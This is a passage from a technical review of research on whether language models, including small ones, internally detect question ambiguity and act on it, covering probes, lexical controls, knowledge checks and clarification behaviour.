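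Their scoring rules also differ. Sadi and colleagues count refusals together with clarifying questions, which raises their rate. But they count a reply that both asks a question and offers an answer as an answer, which lowers it, whereas Su and Cardie count such a reply as asking. Scoring choices can greatly change a result. The two raters in Sadi and colleagues' study originally marked all the withheld answers to reduced questions as right or wrong, except for one reply that contained no text. A check before the final analysis reclassified 238 of them as withheld. Without it, the reported rate would have been close to zero.

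When the models answered a reduced question, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for full questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers named the person or thing the model had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing. Wrong answers to reduced questions contained a hedge such as "I think" about as often as other wrong answers (27.3% against 22.3%). If the models had registered the missing information, their wording might show more signs of it. Defenders of the view that models register ambiguity can reply that training that discourages models from asking questions also discourages them from hedging, and the outputs cannot rule this out.

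How often GPT-4o asks the user a question depends heavily on the set-up. It asked for clarification on 0.5% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) allowed it to ask on 200 AmbigQA questions, and it did so on 2.5% of them. They also wrote 173 questions about company accounts and let the model search, ask the user or answer. GPT-4o asked the user on 99.4% of these.

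All 173 questions are ambiguous. Meta's operating income for 2023, for instance, was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. A model that always asks for clarification is therefore always right to ask, so GPT-4o's near-perfect rate of asking doesn't show that it can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Asking didn't help it much either. It gave the intended answer to only 4.6% of the questions, and 87% of its errors were refusals to commit to an answer after the simulated user had already replied. When Wang and colleagues supplied the intended reading along with the evidence, GPT-4o was right 93.1% of the time.

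When GPT-4o could not ask for clarification, it tended to default to one reading. Given a passage that contained a figure for each reading, it returned the one a non-expert would assume for 37.0% of the questions and the intended one for 12.1%. People shown only the question and the passage also favored the default reading, choosing it 66% of the time, and fewer than 8% reported noticing a second defensible answer. So defaulting to one reading is weak evidence that the reader has registered the other.

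### Reading the signal from activations

Wang and colleagues then trained a probe on two open Qwen models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, to identify whether a question was ambiguous about the part of a company or the accounting measure. The probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common type of ambiguity. They conclude that the models represent the ambiguity but fail to act on it.

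The probe doesn't establish that models register ambiguity. Both types of question are ambiguous, so the probe never has to distinguish an ambiguous question from a clear one. Some words may also be more common in one type, in which case the wording alone could produce the result.

In a second comparison, which does include clear questions, Wang and colleagues ran each question with and without a short text that makes its meaning clear. They used four models, including two with 4 billion parameters. The average activations for the two versions differed most in the last few layers. They warn that the two inputs also differ in length and vocabulary, so the difference in activations may partly reflect the added text. They list a test on the words alone and a steering experiment among the checks still needed.

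An informal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems at first to show a larger gap. It used 3,369 questions from the SelfAware dataset, of which 1,031 have no definite answer because they ask for things such as opinions or predictions. A probe distinguished these from the answerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, weighting both groups equally, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

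However, the answerable questions came from existing quiz collections and the unanswerable ones did not, so differences in style could explain much of the probe's success. The model also declined 641 of the answerable questions, or 27%, slightly more than its rate on the unanswerable ones. A high threshold for declining can't explain that, because raising the threshold on a good signal should cut needless refusals first. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered also lay further towards the unanswerable side of the activation space than those it declined. Perhaps the state the probe found marks speculative questions, which a chatbot can reasonably discuss, and has little to do with whether the model should abstain.

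### What carries over to small models

Most of these models are too large to count as small. Still, a wrong reply from a 3-billion-parameter model is no better proof that it lacks a signal of ambiguity than a wrong reply from GPT-4.1. The argument about incentives also applies to small models, as long as developers train them on single replies and don't reward them for asking a clarifying question. Small models may nonetheless lack the signal, and Su and Cardie's results for Qwen2.5-7B are a reason not to assume they have it.

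The broadest evidence from small models concerns unanswerable questions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models, five of them with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Before a model produces the first piece of its reply, it gives a score to every possible one. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among those that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among those that begin a phrase such as "I don't know":

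$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. AUROC measures how well $\Delta$ separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the chance that a random answerable question has a higher $\Delta$ than a random unanswerable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ten models scored between 0.64 and 0.91 on three datasets. The lowest score came from Llama-3.2-3B on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose designers deliberately made the unanswerable questions hard to spot.

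Even so, $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, and for 41% with Gemma-3-4B. Small models evidently have some signal about whether a question is answerable, and it moves their replies in the right direction but often not far enough. This fits the rival view, except that the models partly act on the signal. However, it is not evidence about ambiguity, because a model might detect that a fact is missing from a passage and still overlook a second film with the same title.

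Evidence on ambiguity itself is thinner. *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析* (貝出 and 井之上 [Naohiro Kaide and Naoya Inoue], 2026), a Japanese conference paper that has not been peer reviewed, tested models on instructions for stacking blocks. "Put the green block on top" is ambiguous if there are several things it could go on. The prompt told the model to output "AMBIGUOUS" instead of a command when it couldn't carry out an unclear instruction. Qwen3-4B's written output had a macro F1 of 0.511, close to the chance level of about 0.5, while a probe on its activations scored 0.606. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 0.533 and 0.584. Qwen3-14B showed almost no gap because its written output improved to 0.624, while the probe scored 0.625.

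The 4-billion-parameter models appeared to hold nearly as much information about ambiguity as the larger one but to use less of it. However, the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled instructions, while the model was given only a few examples in its prompt. Kaide and Inoue also report the probe's best result across all layers and positions, and only 72 of the 697 test instructions were ambiguous, so some of the gap may be due to chance. They acknowledge that the probe may have learned a shortcut.

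Wang and colleagues found that probes could identify the type of financial ambiguity about equally well in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, with an AUROC of around 0.77 for the two main types. The rival view would predict this similarity across sizes, but it would also appear if the probes could identify the type from the wording of the question alone.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on examples of good clarifying questions. On 51 questions it hadn't seen, its rate of asking rose from 55% to 100%. In a later run they mixed in examples that answered without asking, and as few as 7 in 164 were enough to make the model answer directly. Training can evidently shift a small model's threshold for asking with ease. Since all of the questions were ambiguous, the experiment doesn't show whether the same model could learn to ask about ambiguous questions and still answer clear ones.

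## The view that ambiguity depends on what a model knows

If a model has learned of only one film titled *Casino Royale*, a question that omits the year has only one answer for that model, so it has no basis for requesting clarification. A direct reply would show only that the model lacked a fact about films, not that it matched surface features or ignored an internal signal. Small models lack more facts than large ones, so missing knowledge could explain many of their direct answers.

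According to *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, most sentences are ambiguous under the rules of the language, but listeners may not notice it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*. Their example is a question about a "national championship", which could be in tennis or golf. A model can detect the ambiguity if it knows of several championships, but probably not if it knows of only one.

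### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) formally defines this distinction. Its example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows both films has two answers to choose between, while a model that knows only the 2016 film has one.

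Let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the true distribution of correct answers $y$ to a question $x$, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives the answer $y$. Then

$$W(x) = \{\,y : p^*(y \mid x) > 0\,\}$$

$$M(x) = \{\,y \in W(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0\,\}$$

$W(x)$ is the set of all valid answers to the question $x$, and its size is the question's world ambiguity. $M(x)$ is the set of valid answers that the model can give, and its size is the question's ambiguity for that model. Answers that differ only in wording count as one. A language model gives every string of text at least a tiny probability, so "> 0" has to mean "more than negligible".

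The definition of $M(x)$ causes a problem here because it uses the model's answers to the original question. A model might know who voiced the snake in 1967 and still answer "Scarlett Johansson" whenever the question doesn't give a year. Its $M(x)$ would have one member, as it would for a model that had never learned of the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues use a more suitable test in their experiments, counting an answer if the model reliably gives it when asked the clear version of the question. "Know" has that meaning below.

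On this view, a model should abstain if it knows no valid answers, answer if it knows one, and ask for clarification if it knows two or more.

### Two models and a question with three answers

One of Su and Cardie's examples is "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because Aileen Quinn played her in the 1982 version, Alicia Morton in the 1999 version and Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 version. Suppose model A knows all three versions and model B knows only the 2014 one. If both handle ambiguity perfectly given what they know, A asks which version the user means and B answers "Quvenzhané Wallis".

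Now add model C, which knows all three names but always answers with the most recent one.

| Model | Names it knows | Its reply | Best reply given its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Quinn, Morton, Wallis | Asks which version | Ask which version |
| B | Wallis | "Quvenzhané Wallis" | "Quvenzhané Wallis" |
| C | Quinn, Morton, Wallis | "Quvenzhané Wallis" | Ask which version |

Models B and C give the same reply to the original question, so a test that scores only that reply can't separate them. Asking both who played Annie in the 1982 version would reveal the difference.

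### How much smaller models know

Tang and colleagues found that larger, more capable models know more of the valid answers to AmbigQA questions. The number of answers these models know also correlates more closely with the number of valid answers across questions. Even the strongest model knew far fewer answers than the dataset lists, although errors in the dataset probably explain some of the shortfall.

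Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, measured how much removing the ambiguity helps. They picked one reading of each AmbigQA question at random and tested whether six models gave the answer for that reading, first with the original wording and then with a clear rewrite. Google's commercial model Gemini-2.5-Flash rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, while Qwen3-8B barely improved, from 33.1% to 33.7%. Only 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous, so the gain on those was about 16 points for Gemini and 1 point for Qwen. If ambiguity had been Qwen's main difficulty, the rewrites should have helped it much more. Baan and colleagues conclude that some models lack the facts they need to benefit from a clearer question.

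Qwen3-8B is above the usual limit for a small model, and the smallest models know far less. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma3 failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

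These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model should ask for clarification. Suppose that a question has three valid answers and that a model knows each with probability $k$, independently of the others. The chance that it knows at least two is

$$1 - (1-k)^3 - 3k(1-k)^2$$

| Share of answers known | Knows none | Knows one | Knows two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (at most, for Gemma3-1B) | 61% | 33% | 6% |
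| 33% (roughly Qwen3-8B) | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| 69% (roughly Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 3% | 20% | 77% |

The estimate is crude, because a model that knows one version of *Annie* is more likely to know another and because the 15% comes from different facts. But it shows that a model like Gemma3-1B could lack so much knowledge that it would be right to ask about only 6% of such questions. A very low rate of asking would therefore not be evidence of surface matching.

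However, such a model knows no answer to more than half of the questions, so it should also decline to answer those. Models rarely do this. Without special instructions, the six models that Baan and colleagues tested asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of questions. Missing knowledge can explain why a model doesn't ask, but not why it answers when it knows nothing relevant.

Su and Cardie's results suggest the same. When they supplied Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose by 15 to 30 points for the smaller and weaker models and by 2 to 8 for the strongest, so the weaker models had evidently lacked facts. If lacking facts had kept them from asking for clarification, they should have asked more often with the passages. They asked less often, though this may be partly because some passages covered only one reading of the question.

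### The knowledge check

Before attributing a direct answer to pattern-matching, researchers should check that the model can answer each clear version of the question. Tang and colleagues use the first four steps below to find out which answers a model knows, then use that result in the last two to test how it handles ambiguity.

1. Collect a clear rewrite for each reading of the question, and correct any errors.
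2. Put each rewrite to the model ten times, in separate runs.
3. Group replies that mean the same thing. The model knows the answer if at least nine of the ten replies agree and match the reference answer.
4. Count how many of the valid answers the model knows.
5. Ask the original question, and count a direct answer as a failure to handle ambiguity only if the model knows two or more answers.
6. Do the same with clear questions, so that a model can't do well by always asking for clarification.

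The first step takes considerable effort. AmbigQA has six rewrites of "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", but they have only two different answers: Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, and Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it. It also treats "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous, although that question just asks two things. Tang and colleagues therefore made a corrected set of 100 questions, mostly from AmbigQA. The remaining steps take little compute with a small model. Su and Cardie's 575 ambiguous questions have 2,460 rewrites, which would require 24,600 short replies.

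A model can fail the check even when it has the fact stored. Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models often could not produce facts they had stored, especially rare ones. The order of the question also mattered. A model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band first played at that club, although models were generally no worse at such reversed questions when they could choose the answer from a list. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that, in three models, a score computed from internal states ranked answers more accurately than any score based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. A failed check is therefore worth repeating as a multiple-choice question. Rewording it is less promising, since wording made no significant difference in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

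A model may also know that a reading exists without knowing the answer to it. It could have learned that there is a 1967 *Jungle Book* but not who voiced the snake, and it could still ask which film the user means. Tang and colleagues leave such readings out of $M(x)$, so a model that knows only one answer may still have registered the ambiguity, and its direct reply remains hard to interpret. The check is more useful for finding questions where missing facts can't explain a direct reply. On those questions, the model may be matching surface features, or it may have a signal of ambiguity that it doesn't act on, and the check doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

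### Estimating a model's ambiguity without rewrites

Most questions outside research datasets have no rewrites. Tang and colleagues' method for these questions, CircleClar, has the model write its own. The model first lists every answer it finds plausible, and does this six times. For each answer, it then writes a clear question that should have that answer, and answers that question ten times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if it is the most frequent reply and appears at least six times. The number of answers kept estimates how ambiguous the question is for that model.

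Tang and colleagues define a clarification as a question with exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" has one answer, but it doesn't clarify a question about the snake because that answer would be wrong there. Two clarifications with the same answer count as equivalent. If every valid answer has at least one clarification, each answer corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent clarifications, so counting the answers also counts the readings that lead to different answers.

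Small models gain most from CircleClar's extra steps. When Qwen3-4B listed answers once for each of 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, on average only 16% of the listed answers were valid ones that it knew. With CircleClar this rose to 49%, while the share of known answers that it found fell only from 85% to 82%. The 85% and 82% are inflated, because a question counts as 100% if the model knows none of the answers. For GPT-5.5, the share of listed answers that were valid and known rose only from 55% to 58%. The comparison also favours CircleClar somewhat, because the reference answers come from a test of repeated replies similar to its own.

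CircleClar misses any answer that the model never lists, and it can't distinguish a fact from an error that the model repeats consistently. The second problem could be serious for small models. Baan and colleagues saw models explain their own conflicting guesses about a film's cast by inventing other adaptations of it. If a model did this consistently, CircleClar would count an invented adaptation as a real reading.

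### When a model knows both readings

Some models handle ambiguity badly even when they have the relevant knowledge. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (*To Know or Not To Know?*, 2024) tested six models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Apple and Boeing. They confirmed that every model could describe both meanings of each name, then asked for a detail that fits only one, such as a founding year or a date of birth. The models chose the right meaning 85% of the time when it was the one they generally favoured, and 75% of the time when it was not. For example, when asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", one model replied that Boeing is a corporation.

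Only one reading fits each of these requests, so they test whether a model can pick that reading, not whether it asks for clarification. Sedova and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each name could mean anything else. Only Llama-3-70B answered yes for all 49 names. The other five sometimes answered no, even though they could describe both readings.

Kim and colleagues' training experiments give some support to the view that knowledge matters. They had a model add detail to a question from its own knowledge, then measured how much its uncertainty fell:

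$$\text{information gain} = H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{detailed}}$$

$H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the words of the question, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next. A large gain suggests that the model knew something that could narrow the question down. They then trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to ask for clarification, using different sets of ambiguous questions. On a test of questions whose answers depend on place, its F1 score for detecting ambiguity was 41.0 after training on the questions with the highest gain and 35.0 after training on those with the lowest. They suspect it's harmful to train a model to ask about questions that seem clear to it. But some AmbigQA questions are wrongly labelled ambiguous, and these could also have a low gain, so bad labels may explain part of the difference.

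### What users need

A user who wants to know about the 1967 film and is told "Scarlett Johansson" gets a wrong answer, whether the model lacked the fact or ignored it. Judging a model only against its own knowledge can make a weak model look good. If users were split equally among the three versions of *Annie*, model B would give two thirds of them the wrong name and still get a perfect score. A model that knew nothing and always declined to answer would also get a perfect score. The number of answers a model knows helps to explain its failures, but measuring how well it serves users requires the full set of valid answers.

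Kim and colleagues argue that the user is best placed to clarify what they meant. But as Baan and colleagues point out, users may not foresee how a model will interpret their question, so they may not realise they need to clarify it. Even model B could help by replying "Quvenzhané Wallis, in the 2014 film", which would alert anyone who had another version in mind. Baan and colleagues found that instructions to be brief made replies up to ten times shorter with little loss of accuracy, but often removed the words that showed how the model had interpreted the question.

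Model B could also ask which version the user means, because it could suspect that a story filmed many times has had several leads even if it doesn't know every cast. If the user wanted the 1982 or 1999 version, it would then have to look up the answer or admit that it doesn't know. But asking whenever a story has been filmed many times is close to relying on a surface cue. For a model too small to store the casts, this sort of pattern-matching may be the best way to handle ambiguity that it lacks the facts to detect.

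## Whether the internal signal is more than vocabulary

A small model may answer an ambiguous question about *Casino Royale* directly even though it has learned about both films. A probe could show whether the model has an internal signal of the ambiguity, but only if the probe isn't just detecting words that correlate with the label.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes to detect ambiguous questions in three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified 91% to 95% of new AmbigQA questions and 94% to 97% of questions from SituatedQA, whose answers depend on time or place. In each model, the same activation had the most weight on both datasets.

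The ambiguous questions lacked a detail, such as a date or a place, that the clear ones included. An activation that rose whenever a question named a year or a country would separate the two kinds of question well in both datasets without tracking ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the words in a question, so a strong response to "2006" alone could raise the average.

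### Crossing the qualifier with the regime

In the usual pairs of clear and ambiguous questions, only the clear one has a qualifier, which is a detail that narrows the question down, such as the year of a film. But a question can include a year and still be ambiguous, or be clear without one.

| | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Year present | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2022 film *Pinocchio* come out? |
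| Year absent | When did the film *Pulp Fiction* come out? | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? |

Disney and Guillermo del Toro each released a *Pinocchio* in 2022, so a user who asks about the 2022 film could mean either one. A user asking about *Pulp Fiction* doesn't need to give the year because only one well-known film has that title.

Suppose a probe detects only years and classifies any question containing a year as clear. It classifies both *Casino Royale* questions correctly and the other two incorrectly. On a test with equal numbers of all four kinds of question, it scores 100% on the usual pairs, 0% on the two unusual cells and 50% overall, which is no better than guessing.

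Most datasets contain few questions from the unusual cells. If these make up a share $u$ of the questions, the year detector's accuracy is $1 - u$. The made-up set of 1,000 film questions that illustrated how training rewards a cue had 50 unusual ones, so the detector would score 95% on it, about the same as the probes on AmbigQA.

A test should therefore focus on the unusual cells, where a year detector scores 0%, guessing scores 50%, and a probe that reads a good regime representation scores close to 100%. It also needs many film titles, with separate titles for training and testing. Otherwise a probe could learn that *Pinocchio* goes with "ambiguous".

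*Structured but Silent* (2026) describes this sort of test for a different property, the capabilities a query calls for. On ordinary queries, probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got all three parts of the label right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier given only word counts. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to 60% and the classifier's to 39%. So the probes relied partly on wording, but they also used information that the word counts missed. The same could easily be true of an ambiguity probe.

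### Classifiers that see only words

The simplest lexical control is to train a second classifier on the same questions without showing it the model's activations. The usual choice is a TF-IDF classifier, which represents a question $q$ by a weight for each word $w$:

$$\text{weight}(w, q) = (\text{number of times } w \text{ occurs in } q) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions in the dataset and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. If 900 of 1,000 questions contain "the" and 10 contain "2006", one occurrence of "the" gets a weight of 0.1 and one occurrence of "2006" gets 4.6. The classifier doesn't use word order or any facts about films. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the activations hold anything beyond vocabulary.

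Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, applied this control to ambiguity in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. They used 461 image captions with ambiguous verbs and 461 ordinary captions. The probes beat 50%, but a word classifier based on TF-IDF did about as well, so the probes' scores were weak evidence that the models represented ambiguity. In one comparison, the probe scored 58% and the word classifier 66%. The word classifier relied on words such as "man" and "woman", which have little to do with whether a verb is ambiguous. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that 50% is a poor baseline because the two groups of sentences may be about different things.

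Some other signals in language models also turn out to be vocabulary. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that TF-IDF predicted the strength of evidence for a medical claim better than the activations of 22 models. Adding the activations to the word counts didn't improve the predictions for any of the models. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which includes a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, found that whether word counts are enough depends on the property being predicted. Word counts alone detected toxic text well, with an AUROC of about 0.90. They reached only 0.83 when predicting whether a text is positive or negative, while probes reached 0.97, because a phrase like "not bad" means something different from its separate words.

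Beating TF-IDF still wouldn't show that a probe detects more than vocabulary. TF-IDF treats "2006" and "2014" as unrelated words, so it can't learn a general rule about years from a few examples. A model's activations may well mark all years in a similar way, so a probe could easily beat TF-IDF just by detecting years. A fairer control would add two features to the word classifier: whether the question contains a four-digit number, and the question's length.

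### Questions with no answer, in six larger models

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually thorough set of controls on six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. Their six datasets each mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and fall into three groups based on why the answer is missing.

| Why there is no answer | Datasets | AUROC of TF-IDF |
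|---|---|---|
| A maths problem omits something needed to solve it | SUM, UMWP | 0.24 on SUM |
| A passage omits the fact | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue | 0.48 on MuSiQue |
| Nobody knows the answer ("known-unknowns") | SelfAware, KUQ | 0.94 on both |

None of these datasets tests ambiguity between several readings. The maths problems are closest to underspecified questions, and the known-unknowns, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, are unanswerable. The study is still the best guide to what happens when someone checks a regime probe properly.

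Kamiński and colleagues recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, before the model produced anything. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. On the maths and passage datasets, the AUROC for TF-IDF was 0.44 to 0.72 lower than for the probes.

Word counts cannot separate answerable from unanswerable items in SUM and MuSiQue because both datasets consist of minimal pairs. SUM pairs each answerable problem with a slightly edited version that is unanswerable. In MuSiQue, the same question appears with two passages, one of which lacks a paragraph needed for the answer. Nearly every word therefore occurs equally often in both classes.

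The score of 0.24 on SUM is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because twins ended up on opposite sides of the split between training and test data. If the classifier learns from an answerable problem about muffins, it links "muffins" with "answerable" and then gets the unanswerable twin wrong. A score this low suggests that the pairs control for vocabulary as intended.

Kamiński and colleagues then tested transfer by applying each probe to the other datasets without adjustment. Between the two maths datasets, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 across the six models and both directions of transfer. Between the two passage datasets, it was 0.77 to 0.90. These results are hard to explain by vocabulary, because word counts failed on the minimal pairs even within a single dataset.

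Transfer between datasets alone would be weaker evidence. A TF-IDF classifier trained on SelfAware or KUQ also transferred to the other, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91, although it had no access to any model. Both datasets draw their two classes from different sources, so a similar difference in style separates the classes in each. Transfer between AmbigQA and SituatedQA has a similar weakness, because the clear questions in both tend to contain dates and places.

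Transfer between the groups was erratic. Probes transferred between maths and SQuAD 2.0 with scores of 0.66 to 0.94 when Kamiński and colleagues chose the layer using four datasets, and 0.38 to 0.94 when they used all six. So the models may have one general signal for "this can't be answered", several separate ones, or a mixture that varies with depth.

### Removing what the words predict

Probes trained on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on SelfAware but only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, which at first suggested that they detected something quite separate from missing information. The models may represent unknowable facts and missing quantities differently, or the probes may have mostly learned the style of SelfAware, which doesn't help with maths problems.

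To test this, Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that words predict, a method they call lexical residualization. Let $h$ be the activations for a question and $t$ its TF-IDF weights. One fits a matrix $B$ that predicts $h$ from $t$ as well as possible on the training questions (leaving out any constant term), and keeps only the remainder:

$$r = h - Bt$$

A new probe then has to work with $r$.

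The 1,000 film questions illustrate this. Suppose one activation is a perfect regime signal, +1 for clear questions and −1 for ambiguous ones, and score the year as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The best prediction of the activation from the year is 0.9 times the year score. Subtracting that prediction leaves 0.1 or −0.1 for the 950 usual questions and 1.9 or −1.9 for the 50 unusual ones. The sign is still right for every question, but on the usual ones the signal is a tenth of its original size, and a little noise could hide it. An activation that only tracked years would leave a remainder of zero.

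Removing the effect of word counts also removes any real information that correlates with the words, so a signal that shrinks may still have been genuine. If a signal survives the removal, that is good evidence of something beyond word counts.

On SelfAware, the probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 after the removal. The questions that TF-IDF had misclassified provide stronger evidence because they are natural examples of the unusual cells. Kamiński and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on those questions. The models evidently have some signal for known-unknowns that word counts don't capture. That signal could still partly reflect style, because TF-IDF misses word order and tone, and Kamiński and colleagues accept that their method reduces this problem without eliminating it.

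The apparent separation from maths mostly disappeared once the word-related part was removed. Transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models, and to between 0.53 and 0.63 in the others. In those first three models, vocabulary had obscured whatever the two kinds of question share. So lexical cues can make a representation look more specialised than it is, and can also make one appear where there is none. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether known-unknowns have a representation of their own.

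### Conversations that fill in the details

A request in a conversation may start out underspecified and become answerable a few turns later. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations of this kind, with 1,661 user turns in total. In one, a user bakes 6 trays of muffins with 12 on each, gives a quarter away and sells the rest at $2 each. The user reveals these four facts one per turn, so the question of how much money the sale raises can be answered only after the fourth.

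Probes trained on single questions did badly on conversations. In three of the four models tested, their AUROC at the middle and late layers was between 0.20 and 0.55. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate incomplete conversations as more complete than finished ones. Using the probes to decide when to stop asking for clarification would have meant stopping one or two turns too early in most conversations. Evidently, the direction that marks a missing quantity in a single problem doesn't also mark a missing fact in a dialogue.

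New probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.925 to 0.935. But a turn's position in the conversation was enough to score 0.934, since requests become more complete over time. To remove this cue, Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns with the same number, such as all the third turns. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81 over turns two to four, and TF-IDF on the user's words scored 0.79.

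This doesn't prove that the models track only words, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. A better test would check whether activations and word counts together do better than word counts alone, as the study of clinical evidence did. Still, given the controls, a probe score of 0.93 is no evidence of a regime representation, though it would have looked excellent without them.

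### Which words a probe depends on

Another approach is to change a single word and see where in the sentence the signal appears. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) started with 40 ambiguous sentences and altered them in various ways to get 1,529. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, while "book" leaves only the one in which the woman has it, because a book isn't used for seeing. Some replacements, such as "gyroscope", rhyme with the original word, so that a similar sound doesn't guarantee a similar meaning.

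Four models of about 7 billion parameters did poorly when asked whether the sentences were ambiguous. On the variants of sentences like the telescope one, their average accuracies over eight prompts ranged from 36% to 53%. The best of them, Gemma, answered "yes" almost every time, which gives about 50% accuracy when half of the sentences are ambiguous.

Probes did much better. Karamolegkou and colleagues trained them on 142 versions of the telescope sentence and compared the activations at different positions. At the last noun and the final full stop, accuracy was 90% or more from the fifth layer on. At the end of the prompt, where the model begins its reply, it reached 85% to 90% from layer 12. At the first noun and the verb it was only 60% to 70%.

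Models of this type process text from left to right, so the activations at "man" and "saw" can't contain any information about a telescope that comes later. Probe accuracy of 60% to 70% at those words must come from something other than the ambiguity, such as other changes to the sentence or one class being larger, and it is a more realistic baseline than 50%.

The jump at the last noun shows that the signal depends on the word that determines whether the sentence is ambiguous. But Karamolegkou and colleagues also swapped that same word. A probe could do well by detecting whether the noun names something one can see with, which in 142 versions of the same sentence is practically the same as detecting ambiguity. It would fail on the unusual cases for this kind of ambiguity, such as "The man saw the woman through the telescope", which is clear, and "The man hit the thief with the umbrella",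 which is ambiguous.

The contrast between the probing and prompting results is also less striking than it looks, because the probes were trained on labelled versions of a single sentence, while the prompted models had no training examples and were tested on many sentences. Karamolegkou and colleagues suspect that the models rely partly on memorised sentences, because many of the originals are available online. Ambiguous and clear variants both clustered around the original telescope sentence in the activation space.

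### Invented words

A model may have seen a real word like "bank" in thousands of contexts. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) avoided this by inventing words and training networks from scratch on text that contained them. The networks use GPT-2's design, with six layers and activations of 384 numbers, which works out to roughly 30 million parameters. The training text was either recipes or simple children's stories.

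Regneri and colleagues invented two kinds of word. "Structalade" replaces both "structure" and "marmalade", so it is ambiguous between unrelated meanings. "Papango" replaces "mango" and "papaya", so it works like a general term that leaves the exact fruit open. They call this underspecification, but here it concerns a single word, not a question that omits information. In the networks they examined most closely, each invented word replaced only half the occurrences of the original words, so the network also learned the originals.

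To see whether a network settled on a meaning, they compared "This is another structalade, like the other one" with "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade". They measured how far the added word moved the activations at the end of the sentence towards those for the same sentence with "marmalade" in place of "structalade". For an invented word with original meanings 1 and 2, the shift is

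$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\cos(x_1, y_1) - \cos(x_0, y_1)\big) + \big(\cos(x_2, y_2) - \cos(x_0, y_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the activation for the neutral sentence, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations for the sentences that suggest each meaning, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the activations for the neutral sentence with the original word. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction.

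In the middle layers, the representations of ambiguous words shifted towards the intended meaning. Those of general terms like "papango" hardly shifted, which suggests that even tiny networks resolve ambiguity internally without narrowing general terms.

This conclusion has two problems. The sentence that points to marmalade contains the word "marmalade", so its activations could move in that direction just because the word is there, whatever happens to "structalade". A sentence about spreading structalade on toast would be a better test. The general terms also could not shift as much, because Regneri and colleagues deliberately built them from words with very similar meanings. If the neutral "papango" sentence already has a cosine of 0.95 with the "mango" sentence, the cosine can rise by at most 0.05. They acknowledge that this similarity may have hidden a change.

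Choosing a meaning when the context supplies one is different from noticing that the context hasn't supplied one, as with the company names that Sedova and colleagues tested.

### The same controls on small models

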